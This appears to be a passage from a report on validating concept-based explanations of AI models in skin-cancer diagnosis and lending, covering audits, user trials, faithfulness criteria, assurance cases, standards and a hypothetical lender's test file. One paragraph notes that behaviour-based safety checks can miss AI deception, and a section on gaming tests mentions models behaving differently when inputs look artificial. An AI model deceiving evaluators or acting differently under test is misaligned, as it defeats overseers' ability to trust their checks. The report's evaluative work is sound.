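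This check is the most convincing part of the audit, but it covers only one feature. The researchers had no reliable way to add other features, such as an atypical pigment network, without changing anything else. The dermatologists' counts show how often a feature differed but don't measure how strongly it affected the output. It is also unclear from the generated images whether a darker background represents darker skin or dimmer light. Either would be worrying, since all five classifiers performed poorly on a separate set of images that included diverse skin tones.

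The seven-point checklist has no entry for a pink tint, so an explanation of DeepDerm's output based only on the checklist would omit the effect of the lighting.

### Testing an audit on models with known answers

Rahman and colleagues tried to change medical features one at a time. They trained an image generator with seven adjustable inputs, one for each sign on the checklist, and changed one input from 0 to 1 while keeping the other settings fixed. They took the resulting change in a classifier's output as its response to that input.

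To test this method, the researchers trained control classifiers to detect a single known concept, which a good audit should identify. The first attempt failed. For the blue-whitish veil, a haze over some melanomas, they trained a control to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil scores from the quarter with the lowest. But nearly every image scored close to zero, and only 41 of 33,126 reached 0.5. The two groups hardly differed in veil, but differed considerably in blood vessels and pigment network. The control therefore learned the wrong features, and the audit measured a much larger response to blood vessels than to veil. By the rule the researchers had fixed in advance, the audit was invalid.

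TCAV, which tests concept directions inside a network, passed this flawed test. Its example images were chosen using the same veil scores, so it had the same error. An auditor who relied on this control would have rejected the method that gave the better answer.

The researchers then matched each image that scored high on the target concept with one that scored low on it but had similar scores for the other six. With these cleaner controls, their audit identified the target in all 16 classifiers, which covered four concepts, while TCAV identified it in 11. When a second network supplied the labels, the audit succeeded for three of the four concepts, and the fourth had too few matched images to test. Some of TCAV's failures came from the choice of layer. In two of the network designs, the gradient at that layer is the same for every image, so each TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

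The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which should have taught the classifiers nothing about melanoma. A standard significance test still flagged 13% of their responses as positive effects, and the ranking rule would have accepted four of the 18 as detectors of pigmentation. A statistically significant response to a concept is therefore weak evidence unless an auditor compares it with responses from classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

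For pigmentation, real melanoma classifiers passed the comparison with classifiers trained on shuffled labels. Turning up the pigmentation knob raised the output of all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset by an average of 3.12 logits, enough to raise a melanoma probability from 10% to about 72%. It also raised the output of all six classifiers trained on a second dataset. Relative to the normal spread of each classifier's outputs, the effect was about four times as large as in the shuffled-label classifiers. The effect of regression structures, which are areas where a lesion has faded, did not replicate on the second dataset.

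But the "pigmentation" control seems to change the veil more than it changes pigmentation. Turning it up raised the veil score by 7.2 standard deviations and the pigmentation score by only 3.2, as measured by the network used to assess the generated images. A later analysis suggested that the veil explained a small part of the effect, but the measured changes accounted for at most 29% of the variation in the classifiers' responses. No dermatologist reviewed the images. The result supports the finding by DeGrave and colleagues that skin classifiers respond to pigmentation and colour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of either one.

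### Doctors with and without explanations

Audits examine the model, but a hospital also needs to know how explanations affect doctors' decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and moles first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation listed the features the AI had detected, outlined them on the image and gave the AI's confidence.

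The system's diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it only to 73.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the system's diagnoses rose by about 18%.

When the system was wrong, the clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9. The trial therefore does not show that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, but it does not rule out a substantial increase. Each clinician saw only about 15 images, and the system was wrong on fewer than half of them.

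Two findings give reason to be wary of the rise in trust. The clinicians trusted the system about equally whether it reported high or low confidence (6.95 and 6.96 on a scale of 1 to 10). When both they and the system diagnosed melanoma, they trusted it more if it listed the same features they had chosen. The developers had trained the system to give reasons that dermatologists would give, so clinicians could trust it because its reasons were familiar.

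The later trial by Chanda and colleagues did find an effect on accuracy. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with an explanation added. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is less than one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The system was more accurate than the one in the earlier trial. It also showed only its most confident explanation instead of a full list, which may have made it easier to use.

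The dermatologists all saw the images without explanations first, so part of the improvement could have come from a second look. Chanda and colleagues doubt this, because research in radiology suggests that doctors remember few of the images they have seen. A group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown whether a second look helped. Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists looked at more points in an image when they disagreed with the system. The researchers did not report how often dermatologists accepted wrong diagnoses with and without explanations.

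The earlier system diagnosed melanoma whenever it detected at least two melanoma features, so its diagnosis followed from its concepts. The later system has separate outputs for features and diagnosis, so changing a feature output would not change the diagnosis. The trial that found a gain in accuracy therefore used explanations that did not determine the diagnosis. Doctors can benefit from seeing a relevant feature even if the model's diagnosis did not depend on it, so the gain is not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

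The best-controlled evidence on strict bottlenecks comes from people without medical training. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, recruited 705 people to identify fraudulent emails or tell two species of sparrow apart. They randomly assigned participants to work alone, with the model's label, with the label and six concepts, or with concepts they could also change. Each participant saw ten items, two of which the model got wrong.

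The table compares the trials' results for participants who could see the concepts but not change them. In the two lay studies, participants chose between two answers, so those who answered wrongly when the model was wrong gave the same answer as the model. For birds, the figures on wrong advice are calculated from the published accuracies and could be off by several points because of rounding.

| Participants and task | Accuracy without AI | With AI's answer | With concepts added | Followed wrong answer, no concepts | Followed wrong answer, concepts added |
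|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 clinicians, skin lesions | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 63% | 68% |
| 76 dermatologists, skin lesions | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% | not reported | not reported |
| 363 lay people, emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 45% | 32% |
| 342 lay people, birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | about 45% | about 50% |

Only the email study found a statistically significant change in how often people followed wrong answers, and people shown the concepts did so less often. A reader who sees that the model wrongly detected "time pressure" in an email, for example, might doubt its verdict. The bird study did not replicate this result. The evidence so far does not establish that concept explanations increase reliance on wrong outputs, or that they reliably prevent it.

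Being able to change the concepts helped some participants. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. They were right on 88% of the items where they made a change and 79% of the others. But about a third of the participants never changed anything, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Most of the model's concept errors went uncorrected, even though Bogani and colleagues had chosen photographs in which every concept was clearly visible.

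Trust did not rise in either lay study. Participants who actively changed concepts scored slightly lower on one measure of trust than those who saw only the label. This could be a good sign if they had noticed real errors. Bogani and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Furby and colleagues in which people with expertise in dermatology could edit concepts. That experiment had no group working alone or with only the AI's label, so it can't show what the concepts added.

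### From reason codes to a concept layer in credit

Lenders used something like concepts long before concept bottleneck models existed. A credit score usually comes with *reason codes*, which are short standard phrases such as "too many recent inquiries". A scoring model may use dozens of variables, and its developer assigns each one to a code. Several variables about card balances might share the code "high use of credit".

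Which reason code ranks first depends on how the developer combines the variables. Suppose an applicant loses 12, 10 and 9 points on three variables about card balances, and 18 points on one variable about missed payments. Missed payments come first if the lender ranks individual variables, but high use of credit comes first, with 31 points, if it adds up the points for each code. The model and its decision are the same in both cases, so an auditor needs to see the table that links variables to codes as well as the model.

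In 2018, Chen, Rudin and colleagues built this kind of grouping into the model itself. They were responding to a public challenge from FICO, the credit scoring company, to explain predictions of default on home-equity credit lines. Their two-layer additive model sorts the variables into ten groups and calculates a "subscale" for each, such as one for missed payments. If $G_k$ is the set of variables in group $k$, and $h_j$ assigns points to variable $x_j$, then

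$$s_k = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{j \in G_k} h_j(x_j)\Big), \qquad P(\text{default}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k s_k\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts a total to a number between 0 and 1. The subscales act as a layer of soft concepts, and the researchers reported that the model was about as accurate as neural networks.

This design avoids one of the main problems with image models. The subscale for missed payments receives only variables about missed payments, so it can't respond to the name of an applicant's employer. The final prediction uses only the subscales, so there is no residual either. But the subscale measures the default risk associated with missed payments, which is not quite the same as measuring missed payments. Nobody labelled the applicants' payment histories as good or bad, so concept accuracy can't be checked. One group of variables also consists of a risk score calculated elsewhere,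 and the model doesn't show what went into that score.

The largest test of explanation tools for lending, FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), concerns individual variables. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to evaluate tools from seven companies and several open-source tools. The evaluation included separate tests of fidelity (whether the variables a tool identifies drive the model's output) and consistency (whether different analyses give the same answer).

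Researchers could use the same design for concepts, but they should report consistency before and after grouping variables into concepts, and compare each figure with chance. Two tools may name different card-balance variables that both belong to "high use of credit", in which case grouping turns a disagreement into an agreement. Some of that agreement is real, because the tools did identify the same general problem, but broad categories also make agreement by luck more likely. Two tools choosing at random would agree 2.5% of the time among 40 variables and 25% of the time among four concepts.

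There is little evidence on concept explanations in credit. No published trial appears to have compared loan officers' decisions with and without them, and no well-known credit model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a concept layer that people have labelled. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, from 2026, still deals with individual characteristics of the credit record rather than concepts. Results from dermatology can suggest which tests a lender should run, but they can't show that a lender's explanations are faithful.

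### What counts as the right answer?

The two fields differ in what researchers can check. In the trials with dermatologists, a biopsy had confirmed whether each lesion was a melanoma. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it doesn't know whether the people who receive its explanations of a refusal would have repaid.

Dermatologists can also look at a lesion and say which features it has, but their answers vary a great deal. In the trial with 116 clinicians, the researchers compared the features that different clinicians chose to explain their diagnoses of the same image. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average overlap was 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between the clinicians and the AI. The AI therefore agreed with the clinicians about as much as they agreed with one another, which is a low standard. Some of the variation arose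 because the clinicians disagreed about the diagnosis as well as the features.

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. A dermatologist who reviewed 323 images from *SkinCon*, a skin disease dataset, agreed with 97.6% of 1,082 concept labels. The dataset has 48 concepts, but the review covered only about three labels per image. The dermatologist apparently checked only the concepts marked as present, which would not reveal those the labellers had missed. Li and colleagues found that SkinCon's labellers recorded redness far less often on dark skin, and they warn that a doctor correcting a model from the same photograph may also overlook the redness.

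Some credit concepts are easier to verify than anything in dermatology. "Missed a payment in the past 12 months" can be checked against the record by a fixed rule, without an expert. "Financial stability" has no such rule or agreed label. Even a narrower concept such as "irregular income" depends on choices that its name doesn't specify. The nurse from the earlier example earns the same amount every week. But if four months of the year contain five paydays and the other eight contain four, her monthly income has a standard deviation of about 11% of its average. A lender that calls income irregular when this figure is above 10% would classify hers as irregular if it used monthly totals, but not if it used weekly ones.

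Choosing the definition of irregular income that best predicts default turns the concept into another estimate of default. Its accuracy is then weak evidence of whether an applicant's income is irregular. Medical labels can have a similar problem when the labellers know the diagnosis, as they did for the two skin cancer systems.

A lender could instead ask several underwriters to label a sample of bank records without seeing the model's score or whether the borrower repaid. If they agree on what counts as irregular income, their labels can serve as a reference, as dermatologists' labels do. If they can't agree on "financial stability", the lender can replace it with concepts it can calculate, such as months of savings or the number of overdrafts in the past year.

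## What should a validation file contain, and who should test it?

After a lender tests its explanations, it still has to persuade people who did not see the tests, such as a supervisor or an outside auditor. It could give them a *validation file* containing the test results, the data and choices behind them, and the lender's conclusions. No regulator has prescribed what this file should contain for concept explanations, but researchers have proposed several parts of it.

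### A profile of measures or a single score

Alshami and colleagues describe the results of CBM-Bench, their suite of metrics, as a "diagnostic profile" rather than a ranking of models. A hospital can choose the properties that matter for its use. If its doctors will correct the model's concepts, for example, it should check grounding, leakage and purity. Mollapour and colleagues report their measures separately for each concept because reliability varied between concepts.

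A profile can show that measures of the same property disagree. Alshami and colleagues used two measures of whether an automatically discovered concept has one meaning. In the first, a vision-language model describes the image regions that activate the concept most, and the score depends on how much the descriptions vary. The second checks whether those regions form separate visual clusters. Two models, CFM and MSAE, were among the worst on the first measure and the best on the second. Human judgements correlated with both measures, somewhat more strongly with the second. A developer who could choose the measure after seeing the results could therefore justify rating these models as either good or bad on this property.

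Alshami and colleagues also combine three measures into an "intervention risk":

$$\text{IR} = \text{CTL} + (1 - \text{EPG}) + (1 - \text{Purity})$$

CTL measures leakage, EPG is the pointing score for grounding, and lower totals are better. The paper calls the total a "summary heuristic" that does not replace its components, and advises anyone who prefers unequal weights to set them before the evaluation.

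The sum can hide a failure serious enough to reject a model. Suppose one model has a CTL of 0.02, a pointing score of 0.40 and a purity of 0.60, and another has 0.45, 0.75 and 0.68. Both have a risk of 1.02, but the second leaks so much about the outcome that no lender should take reasons from it. The choice of attribution method can also affect the risk more than leakage does. Changing the method moved the standard model's pointing score on birds from 0.22 to 0.65, which changes the risk by 0.43, while the highest CTL among the four cartoon-robot models was 0.108. The formula also has no term for a residual, so moving information out of the concept scores and into a residual could lower a model's risk. It is safer to set a separate limit for each measure and fail any model that does not meet all of them.

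### Defining "faithful" before measuring it

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Sufficiency* keeps only the factors named in the explanation and measures how far the model's score falls, so a small fall is good. *Comprehensiveness* removes those factors and measures the same fall, so a large fall is good.

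Suppose a model starts at a 20% risk of default. It adds a total of 50 percentage points for a missed payment, high use of credit or both, and 20 points for a short credit history. An applicant with all three has a predicted risk of 90%.

| Factor named | Risk with only that factor | Fall | Risk without that factor | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 70% | 20 points | 90% | 0 points |
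| Short history | 40% | 50 points | 70% | 20 points |

Sufficiency favours "missed payment" and comprehensiveness favours "short history", although both tests use the same model and applicant.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered cases the test uses, which model responses count as support for the explanation, and how the test combines the results. They examine these choices in a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for selecting the reasons in adverse action notices. The procedure groups variables into factors and uses Shapley values to divide among them the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

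Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant close to the pass mark, because the notice should show where the rejected applicant fell short. The procedure allows this, but the bank researchers illustrated it with a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each variable.

They find no clear answer for factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the use of credit would lower the log-odds by 4. If the lender's figure for use of credit were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by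 the effect of correcting each one alone can fail too. If either factor is enough to trigger the whole penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

A validation file should state the reference applicant and the rule for joint effects, and give a reason for each. Without this information, a reviewer can't tell whether an explanation failed the test or whether the lender and the reviewer were measuring different things.

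### Arranging the evidence as an argument

Engineers in some safety-critical fields present their evidence as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) builds part of an assurance case around a concept bottleneck model that recognises traffic signs. When the model detects a roadwork sign, the car prompts the driver to take over. The paper uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each claim, through an argument, to narrower claims and finally to evidence.

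The top claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements. The argument is that the developer has found and dealt with weaknesses in the specification, data, design, performance and operation. The researchers use concepts to support four of these five:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is adequate | Concepts describe each sign more fully than a class label does | A list of 43 concepts in five groups, such as shape and border colour |
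| The design is suitable | Developers can inspect the layer that the decision depends on | A label predictor that receives only yes-or-no concepts |
| Performance meets the requirements | The model must find a sign's concepts as well as the sign | Share of roadwork signs for which it finds each of four concepts |
| The system handles errors in operation | Some combinations of concepts are impossible | Rules such as "exactly one shape", which flag suspect predictions |

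The researchers write the required detection rate as $\theta$ and never give it a value, so the case has no pass mark.

They tested the model on 12,630 images. It got the sign and every concept right in 12,288 of them, and got the sign and at least one concept wrong in 285. In the other 57, it named the right sign despite a wrong concept. It never named the wrong sign when all the concepts were right. Every image of a given sign had the same concept labels, as in the bird dataset, so this is weaker evidence than it seems, and the case also needs a test of grounding.

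The rules for operation can also miss errors. They flagged a priority sign for which the model had detected neither a main colour nor a shape. But they would not have flagged the one roadwork sign that the best version of the model missed. The model did not detect the construction symbol and answered "yield", and the rules permit a sign with no symbol.

An assurance case would suit a lender or hospital because its diagram lets a reviewer see which claims lack evidence, but the diagram does not make the evidence stronger.

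### Checklists and standards

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) proposes 14 items for reporting on explanations in clinical software. The first is the purpose of the explanation. Clinicians rate its relevance, coherence and usefulness for action on four-point scales, and developers report properties such as correctness, confidence and consistency. Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding up the clinicians' ratings, except to give a general impression of usability, because each rating measures something different.

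The checklist helps judge whether a doctor can use an explanation, but it would not establish faithfulness. Its correctness item compares explanations with a ground truth, such as a region known to be relevant, so an explanation that accurately shows a model's reliance on a hospital logo would count as incorrect. No item covers leakage or a residual. Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional, and *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* points out that it still needs validation in clinical settings.

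A checklist's result also depends on who fills it in. In *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood sugar prediction, the researchers had clinicians review their model, then concluded that their own work met the checklist's requirement for plausibility. In a test described in *AID-RT*, six researchers scored ten radiotherapy papers using TRIPOD and PROBAST, two established guidelines for medical prediction studies, and agreed no better than chance.

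Formal standards do not yet specify what a validation file should contain or who should test it. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in September 2025, which describes methods that can meet the needs of different stakeholders. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the EU's AI Act that, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, will help developers demonstrate compliance.

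Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the main standards as of July 2026. The quality management standard, EN 18286, had been published. Standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, risk management and conformity assessment were still in development. CEN-CENELEC released the draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), for comment in May. No title on the list refers to testing whether an explanation is faithful.

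Anyone who wants such a test added may have to wait. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a standard can skip its final vote if the consultation is positive, in which case the committee would deal with the comments in the next version.

### What the tester needs to see

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability from explainability. A system is auditable if an independent person can check it against set standards. This requires documents, logs and traceable data, even when the model is easy to understand. They report that many developers treat such records as optional. For a concept model, the records should include where each label came from, which concepts the developer dropped, and how heavily training weighted the concept labels. An auditor cannot reliably reconstruct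 these details from the finished model.

Casper and colleagues (2024) describe three kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and recommend that auditors always state which kind they had. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's weights and internal values. *Outside-the-box* access covers documents, data and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, because queries provide evidence about the actual system being audited. The two positions are compatible, since queries can expose a false explanation but cannot show every route by which information reaches the decision.

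Poor data can undermine an audit even when the auditor has good access to the model. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor only had to compare the models' results between groups, but reducing or anonymising the individual records could increase the errors so much that the comparison became unreliable. They also point out that artificial data made to resemble real records can leave out the unusual ones, which are more likely to belong to minorities. They warn of *audit-washing*, in which an organisation supplies poor data and then claims to be transparent. A lender worried about privacy could let the auditor work with full records on the lender's premises.

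### Evidence for each claim

The table below is this report's own synthesis of the tests discussed so far, not a published standard. It has one row for each of the four claims in every concept explanation.

| Claim | Test | Data | Access needed | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts match their names | Edit the evidence for a concept and, separately, something irrelevant; compare scores with labels from two or more experts | Unseen cases from every group, labelled without knowledge of the outcome | Queries and concept scores; training data to trace the original labels | In any group, scores ignore the relevant edit or follow the irrelevant one more often than the limit allows |
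| The decision follows from the concepts as stated | Record the predicted effect of changing each concept, then change it | Unseen cases, no labels | Concept scores and the ability to replace them | Size or direction of the effect is wrong too often, or shuffled explanations do as well |
| Nothing of weight is left out | List every input to the decision; round the concept scores, neutralise all other inputs and count changed decisions | Unseen cases, mainly refusals or positive diagnoses | Weights and code | Too many decisions change, or the code contains an undisclosed input |
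| A reader can use the result | Ask intended readers what they would check or change; include some deliberately wrong explanations | Applicants, loan officers or doctors from each group | Finished notices or screens | Readers can't name a sensible next step, or staff accept the wrong explanations as readily as the right ones |

The third test can pass even when the concept set is poor, because a strict model may use only the concepts on a short, inadequate list. The file should therefore also report how the model's accuracy compares with that of a black box, to show how much accuracy the lender or hospital loses by using only the listed concepts.

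### A worked example

A hypothetical lender sends 20,000 refusal notices a year that give "irregular income" as a reason. Its model has four soft concepts and a small residual. Of these notices, 70% go to salaried employees, 18% to self-employed people, 7% to seasonal workers and 5% to agency workers. The tester draws 300 notices and recruits 100 readers from each of these four groups. The averages in the table weight each group by its share of the notices.

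The lender and the tester agree on the limits in advance. A measure passes only if its whole 95% confidence interval is within the limit in every group.

| Measure | Limit | Salaried | Self-employed | Seasonal | Agency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score follows payment dates and amounts, ignores payer's name | At least 90% | 98% | 96% | 95% | 62% | 96% |
| Effect on estimated risk is within 1 point of the prediction | At least 95% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
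| Refusal becomes approval with scores rounded and residual set to average | At most 5% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Reader can say what to check | At least 75% | 89% | 87% | 86% | 88% | 88% |

The file fails even though every average is within its limit. For agency workers, the income score uses the right evidence in only 62% of cases, with an interval of 56% to 67%. About 1,000 notices a year go to this group, so roughly 380 give a reason based on the wrong evidence. The good result for readers does not fix this, because an agency worker who understands such a notice will send payslips to address a problem she does not have.

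The result for self-employed applicants is inconclusive. The measured share of refusals that change is 4%, but the interval of 2.3% to 6.9% includes the 5% limit. If the true share is 4%, the tester would need about 2,000 cases to show that it is below 5%.

The tester can approve "irregular income" as a reason for salaried and seasonal workers. For agency workers, the lender should stop using the income score until it has repaired the encoder, and have loan officers decide those cases from the bank records. Deleting "irregular income" from agency workers' notices would make things worse, since the score would still affect the decision. Until the tester has more cases, the lender should also switch off the residual for self-employed applicants and use rounded scores.

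### Who chooses the concepts and the cases?

The developer usually writes the concept list, because it knows the data and the task. Outside experts and people who know the applicants or patients, such as debt advisers, should review the list before testing. The developer should then freeze the list and its definitions. Otherwise it could respond to a failure by renaming "irregular income" as "income pattern", which is vague enough to pass almost any test.

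The tester, or a third party, should draw the cases at random from recent records, with extra cases from small groups. The developer should never see these cases, which form a *sealed test set*. Even with a sealed set, a developer who can keep submitting new versions may eventually get a bad one through by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The file should therefore list every version tested, and each new version needs fresh cases.

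Verma and colleagues say that internal audits help developers improve their systems, but that outsiders find these audits less credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. Under the AI Act, outside organisations called notified bodies assess some high-risk systems, but developers of credit-scoring systems may assess their own. A lender could still hire an outside tester. The tester should have had no part in building the model or the explanation tool. The contract should guarantee payment whatever the result and allow the tester to report failures to the supervisor.

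### Tuning to known tests

A provider that knows the measures can improve its results without improving its explanations, for example by adding easy concepts to the list. In the earlier example, a single leaking concept out of ten gave an average CTL of 0.044. Adding 30 concepts that don't leak would reduce the average to 0.011, but the original concept would leak as much as before.

Another way is to train the model on the measure itself, as researchers have done with leakage penalties and outlined regions. This can improve the model, but the tester should then check the same property with a different test.

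A provider can also choose a favourable attribution method, reference applicant or level of averaging, and a model may behave differently when test inputs look artificial. The tester can publish the properties and limits in advance while keeping the cases, and the form of at least one test, secret. The provider would still know that the income score must depend on income, and a model whose score does so needs no further preparation, though the provider might call the secrecy unfair because it can't prepare for the specific tests.

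### When to test again

A change to the encoder, label predictor or concept definitions requires a full retest, because repairing the income score for agency workers, for example, could make it worse for seasonal workers. Even moving the pass mark changes which refusals depend on the residual, so the third test needs repeating. A new bank data format requires repeating at least the editing tests.

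The applicants can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the invented lender starts working with a recruitment firm, and the share of notices that go to agency workers rises from 5% to 20%. The average on the first measure falls from 96% to 90%, and the number of notices in this group based on the wrong evidence rises from about 380 to 1,520 a year. The lender should therefore monitor the make-up of its refusals and retest when a group grows quickly. Editing recent records suits a monthly check because it needs no new expert labels.

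### Who could set the thresholds?

A regulator could set limits for every provider, but it would need data on how often current systems fail, and little such data exists for credit. Standards committees have technical knowledge but less authority to decide how many false reasons applicants should tolerate. For now, the most practical arrangement is for the lender or hospital to propose limits before testing and justify them by the harm each error causes, after which the supervisor can challenge them. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, a review of colorectal cancer research, similarly recommends that studies specify the intended user and decision in advance.

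The same error rate can be reasonable for triage and unacceptable for a loan refusal. Suppose a triage tool moves urgent X-rays to the front of a queue, and 5% of its explanations name the wrong finding. If a radiologist reads every image the same day, most of these errors waste a few seconds. The hospital should worry more about urgent cases the tool puts at the back of the queue. It should also measure how often radiologists notice the wrong findings, because clinicians in the skin cancer trial agreed with most of the system's wrong diagnoses.

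If 5% of the lender's 20,000 notices a year name the wrong reason, 1,000 people get false information that nobody else checks, although each has a legal right to accurate reasons. If a simple scorecard could predict default almost as accurately and let the lender calculate its reasons exactly, the lender would find it hard to justify any avoidable error.

### Would testing outcomes protect people better?

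A sceptic could object that this effort is misdirected. A patient needs a correct diagnosis, and a faithful explanation of a bad model doesn't provide one. The money for labelling concepts could instead pay for testing the model's diagnoses at another hospital. Outcome tests also avoid disputes over what "faithful" means. *Artificial intelligence in esophageal cancer*, a review from a surgical perspective, supports part of this argument. It stresses that an explanation is not evidence that a prediction is correct, and that a completed checklist cannot replace external validation.

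The objection is strong for diagnosis. If a hospital can run only one study of the knee model, it should test the model's grades on its own patients, especially if its doctors rarely read the explanations. But an outcome test covers only the conditions it was run in. If an audit like the dermatologists' shows that a hospital's skin cancer classifier responds to a pink tint, the hospital can anticipate problems from a change in lighting before any patient gets a wrong result.

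In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for studying the internal workings of neural networks as well as their behaviour, because safety measures based on behaviour can miss sophisticated failures such as deception. They also warn that a partial or incorrect understanding of a model's internals can create false confidence, and they discuss how internal and behavioural evidence can work together.

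Outcome testing has a larger gap in credit, because a lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them. If it approved 200 such applicants, 30% defaulted and each default cost $4,000, the lender would lose $240,000 before income from the repaid loans. The test may be worthwhile for a large lender, and it would reveal wrongful refusals that no test of explanations could find.

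Even a perfect outcome test would not show whether the reason given in a notice is true. The model could correctly predict that an applicant will default, and the lender could still give her the wrong reason.
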